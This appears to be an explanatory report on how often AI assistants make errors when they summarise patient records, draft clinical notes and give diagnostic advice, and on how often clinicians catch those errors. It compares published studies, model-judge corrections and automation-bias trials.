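The study by Asgari and colleagues is one of the largest manual counts, and its results show how much an error rate depends on what the errors are divided by. GPT-4 wrote notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, which is closer to an ambient scribe's task than to summarising a long record. The team ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly to compare instructions and workflows. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and every sentence of the transcript against the note, and a senior clinician resolved their disagreements. All the authors worked for Tortus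 AI, which was developing its own note-writing product.

Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination. The doctors rated 84 of these (44%) as major. Of 49,590 sentences in the transcripts, the notes omitted 1,712 that mattered (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions were major.

The 450 notes averaged about 29 sentences each. If every sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the share of notes with at least one would be 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^29, or about 35%. The results can be stated in several ways:

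| Measure | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences checked | 1.47% of note sentences | 3.45% of transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Share of errors rated major | 44% | 17% |
| Notes with at least one, if errors were independent | About 35% | About 98% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise "1.5% hallucinations" even though a third of notes might contain one. The rate per note is more useful to a clinician who signs whole notes. The table also shows that the notes had more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, although a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission.

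The independence assumption probably makes the last row too high, because errors cluster. One experiment, in which the model listed facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations in 25 notes. The two best experiments had one and two major hallucinations in 25 notes. One experiment used notes written by clinicians, and another started from a deliberately flawed note. The pooled 1.47% therefore doesn't describe any product a hospital could buy.

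### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

Checking every sentence by hand is too slow for routine use, so hospitals use AI models to do it. These models miss some errors and flag some correct sentences as wrong. When errors are rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real errors.

Duke University's health system checked the output of Scout, its own record-reading assistant, for unsupported claims. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues used GPT-4.1, with a modified version of VeriFact, to judge whether the record supported each claim. They then checked all 187 claims in the outputs for five patients by hand. The judge had flagged 17 claims as unsupported, but the record supported 11 of them. The 170 claims that the judge had passed were all correct.

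In several of the false alarms, the judge missed evidence that Scout had cited correctly. In others it treated a fair paraphrase as an error. Of the six remaining claims, two were factually correct but lacked a proper citation. The judge flagged 9.1% of the claims in these outputs as errors, while the manual check found errors in 3.2%.

A hospital can correct for such mistakes if it knows two properties of its judge. Sensitivity is the share of real errors that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of correct claims that it passes. The flagged claims are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

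flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that epidemiologists also use for imperfect screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge flags 11.8% of claims and has a sensitivity of 90%. If its specificity is 97%, the true error rate is 0.088 / 0.87, or about 10%. If its specificity is 92%, the true error rate is 0.038 / 0.82, or about 4.6%. The five-point drop in specificity cuts the estimate by more than half because most claims are correct, and wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. At 92% specificity, a judge would flag 8% of the claims in an output with no errors.

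The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. In Duke's sample, the judge passed 170 of 181 correct claims, a specificity of 94%. With so few claims, the true figure could plausibly be from about 89% to 97%, a range that includes both values in the example above. The estimate of sensitivity is based on six errors. For a usable correction, a hospital needs clinicians to check a much larger sample, including claims that the judge passed, and to repeat the check whenever the judge or its instructions change.

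### One set of notes under four review standards

The wording of the reviewer's instructions can matter even more than the choice of judge. Fox, Markham and colleagues measured this in August 2026 (*One note in three*). They put the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial ambient scribes and collected 565 notes. A language model searched the notes for possible errors, of which it rated 5,898 important enough to review.

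Two models from different companies then tried to refute each finding, and a third broke ties. This left 618 confirmed findings, and 31.3% of notes had at least one. Because several searches could find the same error, the 618 findings correspond to roughly 265 distinct errors.

The team then reviewed 1,295 possible errors in a sample of 115 notes under different standards. Under the strict instruction, the reviewer had to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. Under the lenient one, the reviewer had to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

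| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors confirmed | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, strict, with a tiebreak | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of confirmed errors from 9.3% to 79.0% with the same model and notes. Changing the model under the strict instruction doubled the share of notes with an error.

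Human checks didn't settle which standard was right. Two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed separate samples and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed findings. They also judged all 13 rejected findings they saw to be real errors. The strict count therefore probably misses many real errors, although clinicians may also tend to accept whatever a checker shows them.

Similar differences may explain why published audits of scribes disagree. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of all errors in three earlier audits, but only 23.1% in the audit by Fox and colleagues. When they instead counted the share of notes with an omission, they found 15.4%, close to the 18% another team found with the same measure. They also cite a vendor's study in which the flagged rate for the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reasonable clinical inference counted as supported.

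The choice of standard also affects comparisons between products. Under the strict standard, reviewers confirmed errors for the worst scribe at about 4.5 times the rate for the best. Under the lenient standard, the ratio fell to 1.2, and the two weaker products swapped places in the ranking. A buyer comparing vendors' error rates should ask each vendor for its definitions, denominator and exact reviewer instructions, or test all the products with the same procedure.

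## Error rates found in summaries, answers and advice

Several hospitals have published error rates for assistants that read real patients' records. Some had a model check the output, and some collected reports from the clinicians who used it. Others had physicians look for errors without knowing whether a person or a model had written the text. The rates range from 2% to nearly half of all outputs, largely because the teams counted different things.

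### Summaries in everyday use

Shah and colleagues sampled 10% of Stanford clinicians' conversations with ChatEHR between September and December 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the 719 summaries in the sample against the patients' records. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary, made up of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim, so the other half must have averaged at least 3.7, and a user who finds no errors in a few summaries can't assume that the next one will be accurate.

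The July 2025 pilot had given similar results, with 2.49 unsupported claims per summary. In a manual review, most errors involved the order of events, numbers such as laboratory values, or who had done what. Others concerned the general direction of care, such as a lung work-up described as a heart work-up. Errors in the order of events can mislead a doctor even when every fact is right. If a summary placed Ruth Adler's higher furosemide dose before her June admission instead of after it, her doctor might conclude that the higher dose had failed.

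ChatEHR's figure of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary comes from a model judge's raw counts. Duke gave the same instructions to a different model judge, and a manual check of five patients' outputs overturned 11 of that judge's 17 flags. If ChatEHR's judge were wrong equally often, the true figure would be about 0.8, but Duke's sample is too small to justify that correction. The figure excludes omissions, and it describes the whole system rather than any single model, because ChatEHR uses several.

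The quality of summaries also varies by type. In 2024 Stanford piloted two kinds of automatic summary. Two-thirds of the histories prepared before patients' visits to an ear, nose and throat clinic were good enough to use, compared with only one in eight of the shift summaries drafted for nurses.

Mount Sinai, a New York health system, tested Epic's summary tool, IP Insights, across seven hospitals. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluation in a preprint, and Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main figures. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters and used an average of 5.8% of the available notes. The team built an automated detector that splits each summary into individual claims and looks for hallucinations. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 claims in 671 summaries, or about seven in a typical summary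 of 60 claims.

The detector's accuracy is uncertain. The team developed it on 30 summaries and validated it on five others, where it agreed with physicians on 286 of 295 claims (96.95%). Five summaries are too few to show that the agreement holds elsewhere. Even if it did, the true rate could be as low as about 8.7% if every disagreement were a false alarm, or as high as about 14.8% if every one were a missed error. Yesil Science overstates the evidence when it describes nearly one in eight facts as fabricated, because the 11.79% comes from the detector and not from physicians.

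The low share of notes used doesn't prove that the summaries left out anything important, because much of a record is repetition. But the 11.79% covers only what the summaries stated, not what the unused notes contained.

Bodanki and colleagues also compared 385 pairs of summaries, each made up of an original and a second version generated by the tool. The two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of pairs. A doctor who regenerates a summary after checking it would have to check the new version too. In the accompanying survey, 45.9% of clinicians felt comfortable relying on the output with little verification.

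Stanford's MedAgentBrief pilot relied on reports from the physicians who used the tool. MedAgentBrief, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, drafts the part of a discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. According to Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries*, 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received a draft for each patient every morning for ten weeks from August 2025 and could use or ignore it. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports that the tool produced 1,274 drafts and that physicians used its text in 57% of 384 discharges.

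The physicians gave feedback on 100 drafts and reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. Typical omissions were discharge plans for stable chronic conditions and doubts about the diagnosis. The physicians rated 88% of the unedited drafts as having no potential for harm.

One physician rated a draft as likely to cause moderate harm. The draft said a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but didn't mention that the patient had already finished a nine-day course or that the oral drug was a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers later decided the draft posed no risk.

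These physicians were caring for the patients, which makes a missing plan easier to notice. But they could not report omissions they had overlooked, and their feedback covers only 8% of the drafts. Their impressions of the time saved were also unreliable. Nearly a third thought the tool saved more than 15 minutes per summary, while the measured average was 2.9 minutes. The figures are for MedAgentBrief, which Stanford replaced in April 2026 with a similar tool from its record vendor.

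Older results look much worse. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) covers 100 emergency visits at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). GPT-4's summaries contained hallucinations in 42% of cases, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%, and only 33% were free of errors. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an even older model, 10% were free of errors. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 out of a maximum of 7. Both models are several generations old, so these rates are a poor basis for judging a current product.

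### Comparison with summaries written by clinicians

Clinicians also make mistakes in summaries, and UCSF measured how many. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians compared discharge narratives written by physicians and by GPT-4 Turbo for 100 hospital stays, without knowing which was which. Two hospital physicians independently checked both narratives for errors against all the notes from the stay, and another reviewer merged the duplicates.

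| Average per narrative | GPT-4 Turbo | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Overall potential for harm, from 0 to 7 | 0.84 | 0.36 |

Omissions account for about four-fifths of the gap. The difference in hallucinations could be due to chance. Some of the physicians' "hallucinations" may also have been true, because a doctor who treated the patient can know things that aren't in the notes, and a reviewer who has only the notes will count them as inventions.

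The most serious errors, which could cause permanent harm or worse, were about equally common. The model made six and the physicians made five, and all but one of these 11 were omissions. At these rates, a hospital that discharges 1,000 patients a month would have about 60 such errors a month in unedited model drafts and about 50 in narratives written by physicians.

Reviewers rated the overall quality of the model's narratives at 3.67 out of 5 and the physicians' at 3.77, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the model's narratives more concise and coherent, but these contained 60% more errors. A hospital that asks its doctors only whether they like the drafts could therefore miss the higher error count.

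The study covered short stays of three to six days, with notes that fit within about 31,000 tokens. Longer stays involve more information that a model could omit, although they are harder for physicians too. Newer models may have narrowed the gap since the analysis in July 2024.

Results from smaller comparisons are mixed. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports average correctness scores of 4.52 out of 5 for the model's notes and 4.90 for physicians' notes. The average patient safety scores were 4.06 and 4.50, respectively.

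In *Human medical documentation significantly outperforms ChatGPT‐4o in critical clinical dimensions*, three evaluators rated histories of 20 children with orthopaedic problems. They preferred the human versions to ChatGPT-4o's, and some of the largest gaps were in consistency about time and place. Stanford saw a similar problem with time in ChatEHR's summaries.

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians revised the model's summaries and their colleagues' to the same standard, and they changed less of the model's text.

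*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary care records. Raters noticed 11 false or inaccurate statements in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians', and they scored the AI version higher in 25 of 70 cases. One AI summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for a higher dose of a diabetes drug. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and the repeat blood test was still outstanding. Checking the medicine list would not have revealed this error, because the dose in the summary was correct.

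### Answers to questions about the record

The best evidence on finding facts comes from Duke's trial of Scout, whose answers link each claim to its source. Gao and colleagues asked senior physicians in seven specialties to design forms for staff to fill in from patients' records. The cancer form asked for the tumour's type and stage, the sites of active disease, and all earlier treatments with dates. Twenty doctors, nurses and other staff each completed ten cases. They were randomly assigned to use Scout for either the first five or the last five, and the record alone for the others.

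Participants took an average of 9.67 minutes per case with the record alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, a reduction of 37.6%. Senior physicians scored the completed forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which ones participants had completed with Scout. The team had decided in advance to call Scout "non-inferior" if the 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores stayed above −0.5 points.

| Quality of the completed form | Scout minus record alone | 95% confidence interval |
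|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to 0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | 0.44 to 1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to 0.43 |

Scout met the standard on all three measures. The forms were also more complete with Scout, which suggests that a search tool can reduce omissions when the user is working from a list of required facts, which a general summary doesn't have.

The trial measured participants and Scout working together. It doesn't give an error rate for Scout's own answers, because participants were told to verify them before handing in the form. Participants also knew their work would be graded, so they may have checked more carefully than they would on a busy ward. The trial took place at a single health system, and in each specialty the only grader was the physician who had chosen the cases.

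An AI model checked Scout's unedited outputs for 70 cases. It flagged 27 hallucinations and 24 inaccuracies, and found neither in 67% of the outputs. The manual check showed that many of those flags were false alarms. The real errors in the manually checked sample included findings that newer notes had contradicted and symptoms listed in the wrong category.

Evidence on everyday questions is weaker because it comes mainly from users' ratings. At Stanford, 77.3% of ratings for question answering were positive, compared with 67.3% for summarising. By topic, the positive share ranged from 72.6% for summaries of a patient's history to 95.6% for identifying barriers to discharge. Only about 5% of users gave any feedback, and they may approve a wrong answer without checking it or reject a correct one for being too long.

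Heymann (2026), a technology executive who analysed OpenAI's link to Epic, writes that the company reported that physicians rated 99.1% of 4,363 responses as safe, but published no method for this figure. "Safe" is a looser standard than "correct and complete".

Models have improved a great deal at this task. In 2023, Shah and colleagues tested seven models on questions about patients' records. MDedge reports that even the best results had an error rate of about 35% on realistic tasks. In Cahoon and colleagues' 2026 benchmark, nearly everything the models stated was true to the record, although omissions remained common.

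### Advice on diagnosis and treatment

Studies of advice depend on clinicians' judgement. The largest review of advice given in routine care is *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, which covers clinics that Penda Health runs in Kenya. Clinicians there sent visit notes to GPT-4o for comment in 36,670 consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

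The reviewers found hallucinated content in 50 outputs, or 3.4%. In 14, the model misread a drug name or an abbreviation. For example, it read "FGC" (fair general condition) as "female genital circumcision". In others, it misread measurements, such as when it treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude. The rate may be low partly because the model received notes from a single visit instead of a long record.

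Reviewers found harmful advice in 115 outputs (7.8%), making it more than twice as common as hallucination. They judged that 37 of these outputs raised major safety concerns. The most frequent problem was an unsuitable medicine, in 54 outputs, followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis, in 37. Clinicians wholly or partly followed the harmful advice in 67 cases. A follow-up found no patients who had been harmed.

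Reviewers had safety concerns about 547 (37%) of the clinicians' original notes, and the tool helped reduce the risk in 118 of them. Harmful advice reached the final notes in fewer cases (67), but neither count reflects severity, so it is unclear from these figures whether patients were better off overall.

The same reviewers judged that 99% of the outputs followed local guidelines. That figure includes outputs that "mostly" followed them, which partly explains how 7.8% could still contain harmful advice. A vendor could quote the 99% and leave out the 7.8%.

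Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, tested newer models on harder questions. They started from 100 real cases in which a Stanford primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice. For each case, at least three physicians rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9:

- For a score of 7 or more, the advice should include the action, and leaving it out counts as an error of omission.
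- For a score of 3 or less, the advice should not include the action, and recommending it counts as an error of commission.
- An error counts as potentially severe only if all the raters gave the action the extreme score, 9 or 1.

An updated version of the study covers 20 recent general models and four clinical tools that search medical literature before they answer. The advice contained a potentially severe error in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors.

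As a baseline, Wu and colleagues calculated that recommending nothing at all could cause severe harm in 37% of cases, and every system did better than that. In the other 63% of cases, however, no omission could cause severe harm. A system with severe errors in 24.6% of all cases therefore failed in a large share of the cases where an omission could do the most damage.

Instructions to give complete advice improved the general models but made the clinical tools worse, probably because the tools' developers had already tuned them with detailed instructions. All the systems did worse when physicians changed details of a case that shouldn't have affected the advice, so a hospital can't assume that a good score on one description of a patient will hold for another.

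The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 US physicians. Those with access to GPT-5.4 wrote better plans than those with conventional resources, but still scored below many AI systems working alone. The model had often suggested an appropriate action that the physician left out of the plan.

An automated grader scored the answers, and it often counted an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. For both reasons, the omission rates are probably too high. But each model received a tidy description of the case with the necessary details added, and an assistant that first has to find those details in a long record could do worse.

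### What the figures count

| System and date | What the figure counts | Result | Checked by | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatEHR, several models, 2025 | Unsupported claims per summary | 2.33 | Model judge | Shah and colleagues |
| Epic IP Insights, 2026 report | Share of claims flagged as hallucinations | 11.79%, or about 7 per summary | Automated detector | Bodanki and colleagues |
| MedAgentBrief, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Share of drafts with each type of error | Omissions 25%, inaccuracies 20%, hallucinations 2% | Physicians using the drafts | TechTarget |
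| GPT-4 Turbo, 2024 analysis | Errors per discharge narrative, including omissions | 2.91 (physicians: 1.82) | Blinded physicians | *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* |
| Scout, OpenAI models, 2025 | Unsupported claims per output, before verification | 0.73, with many false alarms | Model judge | Gao and colleagues |
| Penda Health's tool, GPT-4o, 2024 | Share of outputs with the problem | Hallucinations 3.4%, harmful advice 7.8% | Physician panel | *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* |
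| 20 general models and 4 clinical tools, 2026 | Share of cases with a potentially severe error | 2.9–24.6% | Automated grader using physicians' ratings | Wu and colleagues |

These numbers are not comparable enough to rank the products. There were seven flagged claims per summary at Mount Sinai and 2.33 at Stanford, but the two teams divided the text differently before judging it, and neither tested its method on the other's summaries. Longer summaries also contain more claims that can be wrong.

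A study designed to find errors found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's emergency summaries, while doctors reported them in 2% of MedAgentBrief's drafts during their normal work. The newer model is surely better, but the drop isn't a clean measure of progress because the errors were counted in different ways.

Some widely quoted error rates come from tests of tasks other than summarizing records. Heymann cites a comparison of five platforms as evidence about chart summaries, but according to *Ambient AI in Medicine*, an article by the vendor Praxis EMR, the comparison tested ambient scribes on 14 simulated consultations. A buyer should check what material a system was given when its error rate was measured.

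Despite these differences, omissions were the most common type of error in all three summary studies that counted them, one at Stanford and two at UCSF. UC San Diego's test and Asgari and colleagues' count support the same conclusion. The automated counts for ChatEHR, IP Insights and Scout exclude omissions, so those outputs could contain more errors than were flagged, even if many of the flags are false alarms.

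The studies also suggest that most errors are minor and a few are serious. For a hospital, the average matters less than how often a serious error occurs and whether someone notices it. None of these studies was large enough to measure precisely how often rare, severe errors occur in summaries. If reviewers find no severe error in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

### Differences between groups of patients

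There is little evidence on whether these error rates differ by patients' sex, ethnicity or language. The Kenyan study gives one of the few breakdowns by patient group, and it covers age:

| Age | Outputs reviewed | With hallucinated content | With harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 350 | 10 (3%) | 24 (7%) |
| 5–17 | 225 | 14 (6%) | 20 (9%) |
| 18–39 | 730 | 21 (3%) | 56 (8%) |
| 40–59 | 150 | 5 (3%) | 15 (10%) |
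| 60 and over | 14 | 0 | 0 |

Hallucinations were about twice as common for children aged 5 to 17 as for everyone else. With five age groups to compare, one could stand out by chance, so this difference needs to be checked again before it is treated as a finding. The rates of zero for people over 60 mean very little because that group had only 14 patients. Having so few older patients is an important gap because they tend to have the long records that hospitals buy these assistants to read.

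The misread abbreviation and the oxygen level show how errors could affect some patients more than others. The model applied meanings and normal ranges that didn't fit the clinics where it was used. Although these studies didn't test it, the same could happen in a hospital that serves several language communities, where some patients' records contain translated letters, notes taken through an interpreter or unfamiliar abbreviations.

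Most of the studies were also too small to detect differences in error rates between groups. If 3.4% of outputs contained a hallucination for one group and 6.8% for another, a hospital would need to review about 650 outputs from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of 100 summaries would probably miss it.

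## How often clinicians catch the errors

An error in an assistant's output does harm only if it gets past the clinician who reads it. The number that reach the record depends on how many the draft contains and how many the clinician catches:

errors left = errors in the draft × (1 − share the clinician catches)

Most evaluations count only the errors in the draft. In the few that also measure the share clinicians catch, that share varies widely by kind of error. The closest match to ordinary hospital use is a 2026 trial in a children's emergency department, where clinicians removed 82% of the unsupported statements in a model's drafts but corrected only 27% of the abbreviations the model had expanded wrongly.

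### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias can lead clinicians to take a wrong action or miss a necessary one. If a summary gives Ruth Adler's ejection fraction as 60% instead of 40%, a doctor who trusts it may stop a heart-failure drug that Adler needs. If the summary leaves out a spot on her lung that a radiologist wanted to scan again in six months, her doctors might never order the scan, since nothing on the screen prompts them to check the record.

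Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. For *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with gauges to watch, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to report, while students with only the gauges noticed 97% of the same events. Those with the aid also tended to follow its wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them.

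*Automation bias* (Goddard et al., 2012) is a systematic review of 74 studies from medicine and other fields. When a decision aid gave wrong advice, its users were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than people who worked without it. These aids were much simpler than language models, and most didn't write prose.

Workload makes the bias worse. The registration of a later trial, published on MedPath, lists time pressure, tiredness late in a shift, difficult cases and financial incentives that reward speed. A busy doctor has less attention for checking a draft that looks finished. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an argument that a clinician's presence is a safeguard only if that person has the knowledge to judge the output, the mental capacity to do so, the authority to overrule it and a real opportunity to step in.

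Fluent text hides the usual signs of uncertainty. A colleague who is unsure may put a question mark before a diagnosis ("?PE") or leave a gap, but a model writes guesses and facts in the same prose. William Small, a physician who led a study of drafted summaries at NYU Langone Health in New York, said in the Becker's article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* that users need to know that AI "can convince clinicians that what it is putting in front of you is correct".

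Checking also takes up time the assistant was supposed to save. Stanford's MedAgentBrief saved a measured 2.9 minutes per discharge summary. If checking one statement against the record takes 20 seconds, a clinician could check about nine statements in that time. Epic's summaries at Mount Sinai contained about 60 statements each, so a full check at the same speed would take 20 minutes. A legal duty to review the output doesn't shorten this work, so clinicians check selectively and have to guess which statements need checking.

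Omissions take even more effort to check for. *For the record*, a review of voice technology for clinical notes, describes the same difficulty with notes drafted from recorded conversations.

### Errors that survive in edited drafts

In the trial in the children's emergency department, staff prepared discharge documents either by assembling them from standard templates or by editing drafts from an open-weight model that ran on the hospital's own computers. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to one method or the other and analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. They posted a preprint on medRxiv in October 2026, and *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports the main results.

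| Result in the 58 cases with AI drafts | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that clinicians edited before signing | 48 of 58 | 83% |
| Unsupported additions that clinicians removed | 18 of 22 | 82% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations that clinicians corrected | 6 of 22 | 27% |

The clinicians were clearly reading the drafts, since they changed most of them, but they still let through 20 of these 44 errors, about one for every three documents. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have been reassured by the 83% figure and would not have known about the abbreviations.

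Clinicians probably have to look up less to catch an invented fact than to catch a wrongly expanded abbreviation. Someone who has just examined a child knows that the child has no asthma, so an invented history of asthma stands out. But suppose a note on Mrs Adler, who has heart failure, mentions a "small PE on the right". This may well mean a pleural effusion, which is fluid around the lung, but a model could write "pulmonary embolism", a clot in the lung. That looks like an ordinary hospital diagnosis unless the reader has the original note open.

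With only 22 errors of each kind, the percentages are imprecise. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 48% for corrected abbreviations and from 61% to 93% for removed additions. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance. The trial took place in one department, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere.

Raters found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records. But 58 assisted documents are too few to rule out rare harm, and the true rate could still be as high as about 5%. The drafts made no measurable difference to how well families understood the visit. The setting also made review fairly easy, because an emergency visit is short and the clinician has met the patient. A doctor reading a summary of ten years of notes about a stranger has much less to check it against.

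*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, a study from NYU Langone, covered 100 longer admissions, of four to eight days. Ten residents edited pairs of summaries of these admissions, one written by a physician and the other by a model. They had ten minutes to read the record and three minutes to edit each pair, and they didn't know who or what had written the text.

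They changed 31.5% of the text in the model's summaries and 44.8% of the text in the physicians'. Their edits also altered the meaning of the model's summaries about half as much as that of the physicians'. Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions. They judged the summaries first drafted by the model to be more complete, but found more invented content in them. Overall scores were similar.

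The residents almost certainly missed the extra fabrications in the model's drafts, because the senior doctors rated the text after the residents had corrected it. Light editing alone wouldn't be a fault, since the model's drafts may have needed less work. Trust in a computer can't easily explain the missed errors, because nobody had labelled the drafts. Polished writing and the three-minute limit are more likely causes. Real discharge work has no set time limit, but a doctor with eight patients to send home may not have much longer for each. NYU Langone has since linked every fact in its AI summaries to the original note.

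Planting errors lets researchers measure detection more directly, because they know exactly what there is to find. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro and colleagues, 2025), twenty primary care doctors answered simulated patient messages with the help of drafted replies, four of which contained a planted error. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged.

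Twenty doctors are a small sample, and they may have been less careful because nobody's health depended on their answers. But errors were probably more frequent than in a real inbox, and people tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. Messages to patients are also short, and if doctors miss most errors in a few sentences, there is little reason to expect them to do better on a two-page summary.

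### Editing still improves the drafts

Review may still be useful despite these results. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned eye doctors at Kyoto University Hospital to write discharge documents from scratch or to edit drafts by a small Google model. Seventeen doctors finished the task, which covered six invented patients. Specialists then graded the documents, including the unedited drafts, without knowing how each had been made.

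*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, by Song, Park and colleagues, describes a similar comparison of emergency discharge notes at a South Korean hospital. Six emergency physicians worked through 50 patient cases, and the team compared 300 notes of each kind. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports the scores.

| Document and measure | Written from scratch | Unedited draft | Edited draft | Source |
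|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries, overall quality out of 10 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 | Takayama and colleagues |
| Discharge referrals, overall quality out of 10 | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 | Takayama and colleagues |
| Emergency discharge notes, completeness out of 5 | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 | JUCM |

In Kyoto the edited drafts scored higher than both the raw drafts and the doctors' own writing. In the main analysis, the advantage over the doctors' own writing was statistically reliable only for referrals. A single specialist graded each case, and two of the graders had also written the invented patients' records. Doctors who edited drafts finished summaries about a minute faster than colleagues who wrote from scratch, but took almost a minute longer over referrals, and both differences could be due to chance.

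In the Korean study, notes scored slightly lower for completeness after physicians edited the drafts, so a reviewer can remove useful facts along with the errors. The edited notes still scored higher than manually written ones for completeness, correctness and usefulness.

Review can work well when the reviewer already knows what the text should contain. According to *For the record*, human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who has just dictated a note remembers what they meant to say, but people reading a record summary often asked for it because they don't know what is in the record.

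None of this contradicts the children's emergency trial, because an average quality score can rise while particular errors survive. A hospital could get better documents overall from edited drafts and still regularly add wrong abbreviations to its records, which later assistants would then read as part of a patient's history.

### Wrong advice about a diagnosis

A reader can't check an assistant's interpretation of a record by looking up a fact. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested what happens when an assistant's advice is wrong. The study recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the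 researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three cases.

Physicians who saw only unaltered advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw some faulty advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group.

The effect of each piece of bad advice may have been larger than that. If the scores average all six cases and the whole loss fell on the three with errors, accuracy on those three dropped by about 28 points. Bad advice still affected physicians who had twenty hours of training, but whether the training helped is unknown because the trial had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether physicians given partly faulty advice did worse than they would have without it.

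The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so this result isn't out of date just because newer models make fewer mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up with ChatGPT-5.1, found that cues about the accuracy of the advice raised scores by 7.6 points.

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute breathing failure, look at their chest X-rays and judge the cause. In some cases the clinicians also saw the output of a deliberately biased AI model, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. That output lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points.

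Some clinicians also saw an explanation that highlighted the areas of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that these images gave no significant protection against the wrong advice. The highlights often fell on areas unrelated to the disease, but clinicians had to recognise this as a warning sign. A link to a source note may work better because the reader can compare two pieces of text, but it also helps only those who open it and notice the mismatch.

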